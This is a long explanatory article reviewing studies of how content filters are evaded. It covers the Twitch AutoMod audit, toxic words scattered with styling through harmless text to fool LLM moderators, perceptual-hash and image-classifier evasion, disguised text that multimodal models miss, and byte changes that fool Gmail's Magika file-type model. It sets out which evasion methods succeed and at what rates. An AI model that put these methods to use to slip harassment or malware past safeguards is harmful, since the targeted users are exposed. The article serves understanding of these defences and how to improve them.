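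Further tests suggested that AutoMod relied heavily on offensive vocabulary. Almost 90% of the hateful comments it missed contained no swear words, while about 73% of the harmless DynaHate comments it blocked did. The auditors then took 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had passed and replaced the targeted group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod blocked all 110. The comments were already hateful before the change, so the filter was reacting only to the slur.

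This reliance also causes false positives. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in educational or empowering contexts. The auditors chose 20 sensitive phrases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write acceptable sentences around them, such as a statement that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the maximum. The sentences were built around words likely to trigger the filter, so these rates are far higher than the error rate on ordinary chat. But they show that a streamer can't use a stricter setting to catch more hate without also blocking many of the people the filter should protect.

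A filter that depends on particular words should be sensitive to their spelling. To test this, the auditors selected 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod blocked in their normal form. GPT-4o then wrote sentences containing altered versions of them. AutoMod blocked 42% of those with phonetic respellings and about 20% of those with spaces or punctuation inside the words. It blocked 4% of those with symbols in place of some letters and none of those with the words spelled backwards.

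These alterations don't all preserve the message equally well. Many readers wouldn't recognise a reversed word, and people often replace letters with symbols to mention an offensive word politely. The spaces and respellings are better evidence because the words remain easy to read. Each altered phrase also appeared in a new sentence, so spelling wasn't the only difference between the tests, although AutoMod had blocked the unaltered phrases in every sentence. For some very common slurs, including the n-word, AutoMod caught every version except the reversed one. Twitch has presumably given those words more attention. A long list of known variants can work well for a few notorious terms, but it is much harder to maintain one for every insult.

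### Toxic words scattered through harmless text

Senders can spell each word correctly but use layout to change how the words fit together. In *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) used an older trick, forming each large letter from many small characters. People recognise the picture, but its tokens are mostly symbols and spaces. The attack succeeded every time against all the language models and moderation tools in their benchmark.

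*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, published in June 2026, describes a less conspicuous method. The sender scatters the words of a short toxic text through harmless writing, such as a hotel review, and marks them so that they stand out. A reader picks out the marked words and joins them together, while a detector processes them in order along with everything in between.

The researchers varied where the toxic words appeared, whether they were whole or split into pieces, and how they were styled. The styles included bold type, colour, highlighting, capitals, circled letters and underscores in place of some characters. These choices gave 108 combinations. The test set contained 249 short toxic texts covering hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults.

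Two user studies with 370 participants tested which combinations people could still read. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of passages and chose the one in which the harmful content was easier to recognise. This reduced the 108 combinations to 21. Underscores did badly in this study because they hid letters from readers as well as from the detector. In the second, 250 people looked at one passage at a time on a phone, reported whether it contained anything harmful, and typed out what they found. The researchers checked these answers by hand because some participants who reported harmful content had only copied words from the harmless review. After this check, recognition ranged from 72% to 92%, with an average of 80%. The attack used ten combinations in which at least 80% of participants had recognised the harmful content.

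The participants knew they were looking for harmful language, which probably made them more observant than someone scrolling through reviews. The researchers describe their recognition rates as those of informed and attentive readers. In two control surveys with only harmless passages, people wrongly reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so participants weren't simply answering yes to everything.

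They then tested thirteen moderation systems from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and the smaller company Enkrypt AI. The systems were a mix of commercial moderation APIs, safety models that anyone can download, and general-purpose language models acting as moderators. All date from 2025 or earlier. The next table compares how well ten of them detected the original texts, the texts after three older attacks that alter characters, and the texts after a single attempt with the most readable layout, which 92% of participants had recognised. The first and last columns show the range across the five kinds of content, and the middle column shows the range across the three older attacks.

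| System | Original texts caught | Caught after character changes | Caught after one layout attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 45–75% | 62% | 0% |
| Perspective (Google) | 62–94% | 67–68% | 1–6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 75–100% | 78–81% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 92–100% | 92–95% | 7–12% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 75–98% | 77–78% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 61–89% | 66–67% | 12–17% |
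| Comprehend (Amazon) | 78–97% | 82–83% | 0–5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 89–100% | 90–92% | 2–4% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 78–97% | 81–82% | 0–3% |
| Enkrypt AI | 65–97% | 73–75% | 0% |

No system caught more than 17% of any kind of content after one layout attempt. The paper gives an evasion rate of "up to" 83.33%, but that is the lowest figure in its results, for sexual content on Azure. These evasion rates count every toxic text that passes, including those the detector would have missed anyway. ShieldGemma failed to catch about 46% of the hate texts in their original form. The attack success rate excludes such texts, so it would be a fairer way to compare systems, but the drops in detection are so large that it would lead to the same conclusion.

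The older attacks seem to have achieved very little. After character changes, all ten systems still caught a share of texts within the range for unaltered text, so most of the texts that passed may have been ones that the system always missed. AutoMod, by contrast, lost most of its recall to comparable changes in the Twitch audit. This may be partly because language models handle misspellings better than a filter that depends on particular words. It may also matter that the Twitch auditors altered phrases they knew would trigger AutoMod, whereas the older attacks came from a general software toolkit that the researchers had adapted.

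The comparison also favored the new method, because the older attacks changed only the toxic text and added nothing around it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether altered spelling inside a long harmless review would have worked as well.

A second test assumed that a sender had three attempts. If the detector caught one layout, the sender tried the next on a fixed list, which is simpler than automatically rewriting text to get past a moderator. Evasion reached 100% on some systems with layouts that at least 86% of participants had recognised. Without highlighting, which some sites don't offer, it still reached 100%, but the least readable layout had a recognition rate of 84%.

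Four older and smaller classifiers, tested separately, held up slightly better. They still caught 12% to 16% of the samples after three attempts, though they had caught only 60% to 69% of the toxic texts in their original form. A newer and more accurate model isn't necessarily harder to evade in this way.

### How much the harmless text contributes

The visual marks are the new part of the method, but they may not account for most of the evasion. When the researchers scattered toxic words through harmless text without special styling, 70% of the samples evaded Perspective, compared with 99% when the marks were added. The unstyled version resembles the good-word attacks on spam filters, which also add harmless text. Some of the 70% would have passed without any manipulation, because Perspective misses many toxic texts in their original form.

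An analysis of the vectors fits this explanation. When only 10% of the harmless words were left, the vectors for whole samples overlapped with those of toxic text. When 90% were left, they lay among those of harmless text, as expected from the toy average.

However, the 70% figure doesn't by itself show successful evasion. A reader may never connect a few odd words in an unmarked review, and a message that nobody can read is useless to the sender. The marks matter because they let the reader recover the message, whether or not they also affect the detector. Given only the string it received, a detector might reasonably call such a review harmless.

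The researchers varied the threshold for Azure and Perspective, starting from 0.5, but even the best setting gave limited protection. Lower, more aggressive settings substantially reduced accuracy on an equal mix of harmless and toxic sentences. (The paper says at one point that lowering the threshold increases evasion, which must be a slip.) If harmless text has moved a sample's score into the range of ordinary reviews, no threshold can separate the sample from those reviews.

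The researchers argue that an effective defence requires changing the model itself. They suggest training detectors on samples made with their method, or building in rules that stop such formatting from affecting the verdict. They found that adding instructions or examples to a language model's prompt was unreliable, because the result depended on the wording and didn't carry over to new cases. They give no detection rates for a model changed in the ways they suggest.

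They also considered a platform that strips colour and other formatting before it runs the detector. Capital letters would survive this, and about 80% of participants could still recognise a message marked only with capitals. Converting the detector's input to lower case would remove that signal too, but readers would still see the capitals in the post. Normalisation helps against altered spelling because it restores the word that readers recognise, but here it discards the marks that show readers which words belong together.

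A more promising approach would be to keep and use the formatting. A service could collect all the emphasised words in a post and score them separately, so that the other words no longer dilute them. It could also give a model an image of the post as displayed, much as Microsoft's mail filter can read text from a picture of an email. A platform could do either before calling an outside moderation API, without access to the model's parameters. The study did not test these methods, and senders would no doubt adapt to them.

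### From a plain-text test to a platform

A text API receives characters but doesn't display them. Circled letters are characters, so they reach the detector directly. Colour, highlighting and bold type can reach it only as markup, such as HTML tags around a word, unless the sender creates the bold with special Unicode letters. Perspective can't respond to the appearance of a coloured word, so the rise from 70% to 99% must come from markup or some other difference in the string. If a platform removes markup before calling the detector, samples that rely on it should do about as well as unstyled ones. If the platform passes the markup on, the detector receives extra tokens that may confuse it but also mark the words a reader will notice.

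Platforms also limit which samples a sender can post. According to the study, YouTube comments support only two of the useful styles, bold type and circled letters, and Reddit shows highlighting in grey instead of the yellow that participants saw.

Length is another constraint. In one of the test sets, harmless words outnumbered toxic ones by more than twenty to one, so an eight-word insult would come with over 160 other words. The resulting text, at roughly 900 characters, would be too long for a standard post on X (280 characters) or a comment on Stack Overflow (600). Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention, so some toxic words in the longest samples may not have been scored. The cutoff can't explain most of the result, though, because at least 94% of samples still evaded Perspective when the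 researchers shortened the harmless text to various degrees. Azure's results were similar.

It is less certain that abusive users would write this way. The samples in the second user study resembled real reviews with unrelated abuse scattered through them, and almost anyone would find such a marked-up review strange. The researchers offer no evidence that people already post such messages. A sender writing for a casual audience would lose readers who miss the pattern or don't bother to decode it. This is less of a problem for someone harassing a particular person, because the target is likely to look closely.

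The researchers tested their samples only on moderation systems, not on a live platform, so the tests left out account history, user reports and human review. User reports might be especially effective here, because nine out of ten attentive readers can recognise such a message and could therefore report it. But somebody has to read the abuse before reporting it, and a service that reviews reports with the same kind of model may repeat the error.

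The Twitch audit revealed some of these other checks. Some of the auditors' messages, most of them containing particular slurs, reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue, apparently because of an undocumented platform-wide blocklist. Twitch also kept banning the auditors' automated accounts, even though they stayed within its message rate limits, and the team had to create about 30 of them. But those accounts sent thousands of messages. The same checks would have far less to detect if someone posted a single altered insult from an established account.

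## Changed images and matching against known files

Services catch prohibited images by matching and by classification. Matching compares an upload with a list of pictures and videos that someone has already judged prohibited. Classification judges a picture by what it shows, even if nobody has reviewed it before. The two methods fail under different changes to an image, so a picture that gets past one may not get past the other.

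### Exact and approximate matches

An exact hash, such as SHA-256, changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so re-saving, resizing or cropping a picture prevents a match.

A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. A typical example is PDQ, which Meta released in 2019. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) describes how it works. PDQ shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 pixels in shades of grey and measures how strongly 256 broad patterns of light and dark are present. Patterns whose strength is above the median become 1s, and the rest become 0s. This process discards colour and fine detail, so compressing the file hardly affects the hash.

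To compare two pictures, the service counts the bits that differ between their hashes, a number called the Hamming distance. If *h* is the hash, *d* the distance and *T* the cut-off, the service flags an upload *X* when at least one known picture *X*ᵢ satisfies

$$d\big(h(X),\,h(X_i)\big)\le T$$

A simpler hash shows what the cut-off does. It divides each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and assigns 1 to every square that is brighter than the picture's average and 0 to the rest.

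| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Known prohibited picture | 1110 1101 1000 0001 | – |
| Compressed copy | 1110 1101 1000 0011 | 1 |
| Cropped copy | 1100 1101 1001 0011 | 3 |
| Mirrored copy | 0111 1011 0001 1000 | 8 |
| Innocent picture with a similar layout | 1110 1100 1100 0011 | 3 |

With a cut-off of 1, the service catches only the compressed copy. Raising the cut-off to 3 catches the cropped copy too, but it also flags the innocent picture, and no cut-off separates those two. The mirrored copy differs in half its bits, as an unrelated picture would on average.

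Looser cut-offs also produce more matches by pure chance. If the *k* bits of an unrelated picture were independent coin tosses, the probability that it fell within *T* bits of one known picture would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{k}}\sum_{i=0}^{T}\binom{k}{i}$$

The chance that two random 16-bit hashes match is 17/65,536 with a cut-off of 1 differing bit and 697/65,536, 41 times as high, with a cut-off of 3. The risk of a false match grows with the number of known pictures, because the system compares every upload with all of them. With 100 known pictures, an innocent upload would have a 2.6% chance of a false match at a cut-off of 1 and a 66% chance at a cut-off of 3.

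Real hashes are longer to avoid this. The documentation of one PDQ implementation on pkg.go.dev quotes a recommended cut-off of 31 differing bits out of 256, or 12%. Two random 256-bit hashes would almost never be that similar, so the remaining false matches come mostly from pictures that really do look alike. *MONET* (2026), which describes cleaning a large image collection, used a 64-bit hash and found that distances of up to 4 still identified copies of the same image, while larger distances began to include unrelated images with a similar layout.

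### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. The company's classifiers did not flag the broadcast. Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, explained that such systems need thousands of training examples and few videos like this one exist. A more sensitive system might also have flagged thousands of harmless video-game streams and overwhelmed the reviewers. No user reported the video until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

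*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) says that after Facebook removed the original video, it hashed the video so that its systems would automatically remove visually similar copies. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) attributed the 300,000 to the number of different versions in circulation. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

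Some of these versions came from a group of users who kept re-editing the video to defeat the matching. Many others came from people who weren't trying to evade anything, some of whom wanted to condemn the attack. These people filmed a television with a phone, recorded their computer screens (some copies showed the browser's bookmarks bar), or reposted clips that websites had re-cut. Their copies had the same effect on the matcher as deliberate evasion.

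Facebook responded by adding the new versions to its list and sharing them with other companies. It also began matching the soundtrack, since filming a screen changes the picture far more than the sound. Both measures helped with versions that resembled something on the list, but somebody still had to find each substantially new version before the system could match it.

The two figures imply that Facebook stopped 80% of the copies at upload, but the total includes only copies that Facebook found within a day, so 80% isn't the system's recall. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that the company later gave a total of 4.5 million removed items, covering all content related to the attack and not just the video.

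### Perceptual hashes against edited pictures

Facebook published counts but no test of its matcher. McKeown and Buchanan (2022) came closer to such a test in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, for which they made edited copies of 250,000 photographs from Flickr. The table gives the average share of bits each edit changed in three hashes: PDQ, the older pHash, and NeuralHash, which Apple built with a neural network to find images of child abuse.

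| Edit | PDQ | pHash | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Enlarged by half | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Reduced to a thumbnail | 7.2% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Small watermark in a corner | 10.3% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| 5% cropped from each side | 32.6% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| Black border added | 39.5% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| Mirrored | 49.8% | 49.0% | 28.2% |
| Unrelated photographs | 50.0% | 49.0% | 49.7% |

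At PDQ's recommended cut-off of 12%, the average compressed, resized or watermarked copy would match the original, but the average cropped or bordered copy would not. PDQ also treats a mirrored copy as a different picture. A crop that a viewer would barely notice therefore interferes with matching far more than compression that visibly spoils the image.

Loosening the cut-off enough to catch cropped copies would flag far too many innocent pictures. The average crop changes about 83 bits of a PDQ hash. Jain and colleagues estimated how many innocent pictures a service would flag if it compared 4.5 billion shared images a day, roughly WhatsApp's traffic in 2017, with a list of 100,000 known ones. Their estimate was about 1 million a day at a cut-off of 70 bits, about 130 million at 85 bits, and about 1.6 billion at 90 bits. It is better to handle common edits separately. McKeown and Buchanan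 suggest processing mirrored and bordered pictures before matching, and a service could hash every upload twice, once as it arrived and once flipped.

Published results on deliberate attacks conflict. Jain and colleagues searched automatically for a small change that would push a picture past the matching cut-off, and succeeded for more than 99.9% of images. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that PDQ, NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA are notably robust.

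Much of the disagreement comes from the rules each study set. Jain and colleagues were studying systems that would run on the user's own phone, so they let the attacker look up as many hashes as needed. Madden and colleagues allowed about 5,000 lookups, limited how much the picture could be damaged, and counted a success only if at least 30% of the hash changed. Under these rules, no attack on PDQ worked on more than 1% of pictures. But PDQ's recommended cut-off is much lower than 30%. The best attack on PDQ succeeded on 64% of pictures when a 10% change was enough, and on 10% of pictures when the change had to reach 20%. Even at 30%, the best attack on PhotoDNA worked on 92% of pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Few senders need such methods, because in the same study simply rotating the picture changed at least 10% of the hash every time, for all three systems.

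Newer matchers use neural networks trained to recognise altered copies. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested such matchers along with older hashes, using registries of up to 98,985 images. They wanted to trace pictures to their origin, but the matching problem is the same. With the cut-off set to allow one false match in ten million comparisons, the best matcher found 75.5% of the altered images. Its training data is licensed only for non-commercial use, and the best model that companies can freely use found 65.0%. Even at that strict error rate, a picture with no copy in a registry of 98,985 images has about a 1% chance of a false match. In practice, the false matches were concentrated among near-identical product photographs.

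A service can't quickly switch to a better hash, because companies that share lists usually exchange only the hashes, and a new kind of hash has to be computed from the original files. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) therefore proposes strengthening an existing hash without retraining it, by protecting the stored reference and changing how the service decides whether a file matches.

The larger gap may be that services don't use matching everywhere. eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025), from Australia's online safety regulator, reports that YouTube's hash matching for known terrorist videos found only exact copies between April 2023 and February 2024, at least four years after Christchurch. Google later told the regulator that classifiers had also been used to find altered versions, so YouTube could catch more than its hash matching alone would suggest. eSafety's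 *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts* adds that Apple, Discord, Google and Microsoft did not match against known child abuse material on all parts of their services, so senders did not need to alter files to avoid matching on the parts left out.

### Seven ordinary changes and three moderation services

A new picture isn't on any list, so the service has to classify it. *Old Tricks, New Models*, the July 2026 audit, tested three commercial classifiers: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon's Rekognition and Google Cloud's SafeSearch. The researchers sent about 600,000 queries and used seven changes available in ordinary image software. Three are fixed: turning the picture grey, inverting its colours, and swapping its red, green and blue channels. The other four can be adjusted in strength: two kinds of blur, random noise added to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered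 pixels black or white.

The audit calculated attack success rates from each service's own verdicts on the unaltered pictures, not from the labels in the datasets. OpenAI's service gives a yes-or-no answer, but Amazon's and Google's don't, so the researchers counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon returned any warning label or Google rated any category "likely" or "very likely". A platform with a different rule would get different rates.

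The researchers gave all three services the same 1,000 pornographic images. Before the images were changed, Amazon flagged 962, Google 985 and OpenAI 912. The researchers then tested OpenAI's service on 3,010 images from UnsafeBench's sexual content, violence and self-harm categories, and on 11,605 memes from Hateful Memes, where the harm often comes from the combination of picture and caption. The table shows how many of the flagged images went undetected after each fixed change.

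| Change | Amazon, pornography | Google, pornography | OpenAI, pornography | OpenAI, UnsafeBench | OpenAI, Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

Inverting the colours got about 423 pictures past Amazon, compared with about 62 past Google and 74 past OpenAI. The audit doesn't establish why, and Amazon publishes too little about its model for outsiders to tell. The weakness isn't inherent in classifying images, because two competitors largely avoided it on the same pictures.

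Enough noise destroys any picture, so the researchers limited the adjustable changes using a structural similarity score (MS-SSIM), on which 1 means identical. They applied the strongest setting that kept each picture above a chosen score. With a minimum of 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise got 45.53% of the caught images past Amazon, 31.68% past Google and 30.37% past OpenAI. Google's advantage over Amazon was much smaller here than with inverted colours, so a service's result on one change does not reliably predict its result on another.

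OpenAI's results varied just as much with the type of content. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm images were the easiest to get past the detector on average, followed by sexual content, while violence was the hardest at most similarity levels. A platform that tested its detector only on pornography would have greatly overestimated how well it caught other content.

One possible reason is that most of the pornographic images were obvious cases. OpenAI's service flagged 91% of them before any change, but only 704 of the 3,010 UnsafeBench images and 1,337 of the memes. If many of the flagged UnsafeBench images and memes scored just above the threshold, almost any change could have pushed some of them below it. The seven changes did not include a harmless control, such as re-saving the file, to show how often the verdict flips when the image is barely altered.

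The meme results are weak evidence of how well OpenAI's service detects hate that depends on reading a caption together with a picture. OpenAI's documentation says that the service's hate and harassment categories apply only to text, so the researchers left unsupported categories out of UnsafeBench. The memes that the service flagged presumably contained sexual, violent or self-harm content.

### What a viewer would still accept

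The audit used a similarity score as a substitute for checking whether people could recognise the altered pictures. The score is an imperfect measure of this. Inverting the colours changes nearly every pixel, but the subject usually remains obvious. Heavy salt-and-pepper noise at a score of 0.6 may leave one picture clear and make another unrecognisable.

The audit's most dramatic figures came from tests that set no limit on how much an altered image could differ from the original. As the researchers increased the strength of each alteration step by step, every pornographic image that OpenAI's service had caught eventually passed with random noise, and 99.56% passed with salt-and-pepper noise. With the two kinds of blur, 86% and 89% passed. A good detector should stop flagging a picture once nothing recognisable is left, so the strength at which pictures first passed is more useful than these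 totals. For both kinds of noise, the typical picture first passed at about 40% of the maximum strength tested.

Viewers can also recognise a picture without wanting it. A commercial distributor of pornography would lose customers by sending negatives, but using them would be much less of a drawback for someone who wants to shock or harass a stranger.

Only the pornography test compared the three services. The rest of the audit covers only OpenAI's, largely because it is free, and Amazon's and Google's may have different weak points. The researchers also submitted pictures directly to the services, whereas a platform can add its own checks. If the picture is already known, matching should cope well with the changes that troubled the classifiers. PDQ discards colour, so a grey copy gets nearly the same hash. A negative reverses every pattern of light and dark, so nearly all the bits in its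 hash should flip. McKeown and Buchanan point out that a distance between two hashes close to the maximum is as unlikely by chance as one close to zero, and that a service could treat it as a match too. For a new picture, a platform could submit both the upload and its negative to the classifier, though it would pay for two checks.

### Writing that people can read and models miss

Spammers once put their text in images to evade word filters. Multimodal language models should have made this tactic ineffective, because they can read text in an image and judge its meaning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Making MLLMs Blind*, tested this with 1,700 images containing disguised harmful text. They collected seven of the nine kinds of disguise from the web and generated the other two. Three people checked each image, and it stayed in the set only if at least two agreed on what was written in it.

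The researchers asked each model to copy out any text in the image and then classify the image as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of images each model classified as safe, and how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the group at reading text, copied the harmful text. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of open models.

| Disguise | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL | Text copied by Gemini |
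|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 98.0% | 80.0% | 89.0–94.5% | 40.2% |
| Partly covered text | 98.9% | 82.9% | 87.1–92.5% | 22.7% |
| Text close to the background colour | 99.5% | 96.0% | 95.4–99.0% | 5.5% |
| Messy handwriting | 95.4% | 60.8% | 73.0–79.5% | 44.4% |
| Distorted or decorative lettering | 100.0% | 91.0% | 91.0–94.5% | 21.1% |
| Words formed by the shapes in a scene | 99.5% | 98.8% | 95.5–99.0% | 1.8% |
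| Harmful text within a mass of other text | 98.0% | 84.0% | 85.0–88.0% | 62.6% |
| Text made to look like an everyday object | 99.0% | 87.0% | 83.0–96.0% | 72.0% |
| Message split across several parts of a picture | 99.0% | 80.0% | 81.0–91.0% | 58.0% |

Handwriting was the least effective disguise for every model. Scenes whose trees or rocks form large letters were among the most effective. A person who looks at the whole picture sees the word, but the models described the landscape. Larger models did hardly better. The largest Qwen3-VL model let through 90.4% of all the images, and the smallest let through 91.9%.

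Li and colleagues distinguish the first six disguises, where the models mostly failed to read the text, from the last three, where they often read it but missed its meaning. The evidence for the second kind of failure is weaker than it looks, because they counted the text as copied if every character in it appeared somewhere in the model's answer. A model that transcribes a long page of English will produce most of the alphabet, so it could pass this test without finding the harmful sentence. The test is stricter for Chinese, the other language in the set, because Chinese has thousands of characters.

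The pass rates may also overstate how often the attack works, because they include images whose words a model might have passed even in plain type. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

One of the two repairs the researchers tried was instructing the largest Qwen3-VL to inspect each image step by step. This lowered its pass rate from 90.4% to 83.2% and raised false positives on ordinary web images from 1.5% to 4.2%. It did not help with words formed by the shapes in a scene, because a model can't reason about text it hasn't detected.

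Adversarial training helped much more. After the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half of the disguised images and an equal number of harmless ones, it passed only 13.5% of the remaining disguised images, down from 95.0%. But the share of harmful texts it could copy rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%. When the text was close to the background colour, the model flagged about three quarters of the images but copied the harmful words in fewer than one in twenty. Li and colleagues infer that it had mostly learned to recognise the style of the disguised images. False positives rose from 1.6% to 8.2%, again on ordinary web images. If the model is reacting to style, the rate would probably be higher for harmless messages in the same styles, such as a birthday greeting in decorative lettering.

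## One weak component in a chain: the file-type model in Gmail

A malicious file can get through a detection pipeline if an earlier component sends it away from the scanner that would have recognised it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that changing a few bytes could cause this failure in Gmail, where the file-type model Magika helps decide which scanner receives an attachment. They also tested six repairs, and Google deployed one of them.

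### Why Gmail sorts attachments by type

Malicious code sits in different places in different kinds of file. A Word document may carry it in a macro, a small program stored inside the document, while a Windows program consists largely of code. A scanner has to take a file apart correctly before it can look for anything suspicious. Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) describes scanners with a separate analyser for each type of document, which extracts macros, undoes disguises in the code and looks for common attack patterns. A list of known bad files can't replace this analysis, because 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next.

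Gmail was already processing more than 300 billion attachments a week in 2020, and its specialised scanners need too much computation to run on all of them, so it has to identify each file's type first. It can't rely on the extension, such as ".pdf", because the sender chooses it. Older identification tools use hand-written rules to look for characteristic bytes, and small differences in a file can defeat those rules. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard tool that recognised a line of JavaScript only when there were no spaces around the equals sign.

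Magika uses a neural network of about one megabyte instead of rules. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, or 1,536 in total, however large the file is. The version in the study recognised 113 file types. It gives each type a probability and returns the most likely one, or a generic label if no type reaches its threshold. Reading so little keeps the model fast, at about 6 milliseconds per file on a single processor, but leaves 99.98% of a ten-megabyte file unread.

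Magika identifies ordinary files accurately. Its average F1 score was 99% on 1.2 million test files, while the best of four older tools reached 88% even on the file types it supported. Google's *Magika* (2024), the announcement of the model's public release, reports that better identification let the company check 11% more files with its specialised document scanners. The component that Nasr and colleagues attacked had therefore improved Gmail's protection against ordinary malware.

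### How a wrong label defeats a good scanner

A simple formula shows how much depends on the router. Let *r* be the chance that it sends a malicious file to the right scanner, *s* the share of malicious files that the right scanner detects, and *w* the share that a wrong scanner detects. The overall detection rate *D* is

$$D = r\,s + (1-r)\,w$$

The values in the table are illustrative, since Nasr and colleagues don't report how well Gmail's scanners perform.

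| Situation | *r* | *s* | *w* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Attack on the router | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Same attack, perfect specialised scanner | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 14.5% |
| Same attack, better scanning of misrouted files | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 54.5% |

The attack cuts detection from 94% to 14% entirely by misrouting files away from the specialised scanner. Even a perfect scanner recovers only half a percentage point because, as with TikTok's router, a later stage can't catch what never reaches it. Giving misrouted files a better general check would help far more.

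The formula assumes that a single router chooses a single scanner. But Gmail has more than one way of identifying files, and Google says that its document scanner runs in parallel with others and that a decision engine combines their results. The slides for *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free* add that sandboxes supplement detection when needed. So fooling Magika would not necessarily reduce Gmail's own *r* to 0.10.

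Routing failures long predate Magika. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) tested 36 antivirus scanners with simple viruses they could already recognise. The researchers changed only the information that describes a file's type and structure, not the malicious code. Some changes made a scanner mistake the file's type, and others made it parse the file incorrectly. Every scanner failed against both kinds of change.

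Criminals have exploited the same weakness without calculating gradients. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied polyglots, files that are valid in two or more formats at once. A scanner that identifies only the harmless format may not check the other for malicious code. Their survey of public threat reports found 30 such files and 15 attacks that used them, including some linked to the banking trojan IcedID and the North Korean group Lazarus.

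A service can also miss an attachment before it reaches any router. *Inbox Invasion* (Black Hat, 2025), a conference talk, and *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026) both cover malformed messages that a mail gateway and the recipient's mail program interpret differently. The gateway may fail to extract an attachment that the mail program later displays, so nothing scans it.

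### Thirteen changed bytes

Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers might use the published model to find small changes to files that would fool it. Seven of the people who built Magika joined Nasr's team, which set out to measure how small those changes could be. With the Gmail team's permission, they sent several files through the service and confirmed that it was running the public version. They therefore had an exact copy of the production model to attack, which people who attack commercial services rarely have.

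Their method came from an attack on language models. It uses the gradient to estimate which bytes most influence Magika's output, tries replacements for them, and keeps the replacement that gives the correct type the lowest probability. It repeats this until the label changes.

The team used 1,130 files, ten of each type Magika recognised. They first let the attack change any byte, even if the file would no longer open. Over half the files needed fewer than three changes. Five changes, or 0.3% of the bytes Magika reads, were enough for 90% of files, and ten were enough for nearly all.

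A file that doesn't open is no use to an attacker, so the team then changed only bytes that a program ignores or tolerates, such as those in comments and descriptive fields. They tested seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, Linux programs and JavaScript. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 changed bytes, and it always succeeded with more changes. Office documents needed the most changes. The restriction raised the number of bytes an attacker had to change from five to 13, which is hardly an obstacle, since most common formats have room for more than a thousand such bytes in the part of the file that the team examined.

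The 90% measures how often Magika gave a wrong label, not how much malware got through Gmail. Most of the files were probably harmless. They came from Magika's own test set, whose creators had excluded any file they got from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, if an antivirus program flagged it. Using harmless files makes little difference when testing Magika, which identifies file types rather than malware, but it leaves the rest of the pipeline untested.

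Any wrong label also counted as a success, even a Word document labelled as a spreadsheet, although both might go to the same Office scanner. At ten files per type, the seven formats account for only 70 of the 1,130 files. The attack worked so consistently that a larger sample would probably not change the conclusion about Magika, but the figure is much weaker evidence about Gmail as a whole.

### One malicious PDF

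To test the whole pipeline, the team tried to send a malicious PDF between two Gmail accounts they controlled. They had to do several things besides fool Magika.

They chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, so that Gmail's quick search for known signatures would not stop it. It is reasonable to assume that real attackers would have such a file, because malicious documents change often. They also altered the file so that traditional identification tools would not recognise it as a PDF. They removed the ".pdf" extension because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to its PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. Gmail's interface blocked files ending in ".exe" before Magika could examine them.

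Gmail delivered the altered PDF. It opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can identify a PDF without its extension. On other systems the recipient might have to add the extension or choose a program by hand, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that some people would be less likely to open such a file. An attacker could try to persuade them to open it, but would lose some victims at each extra step.

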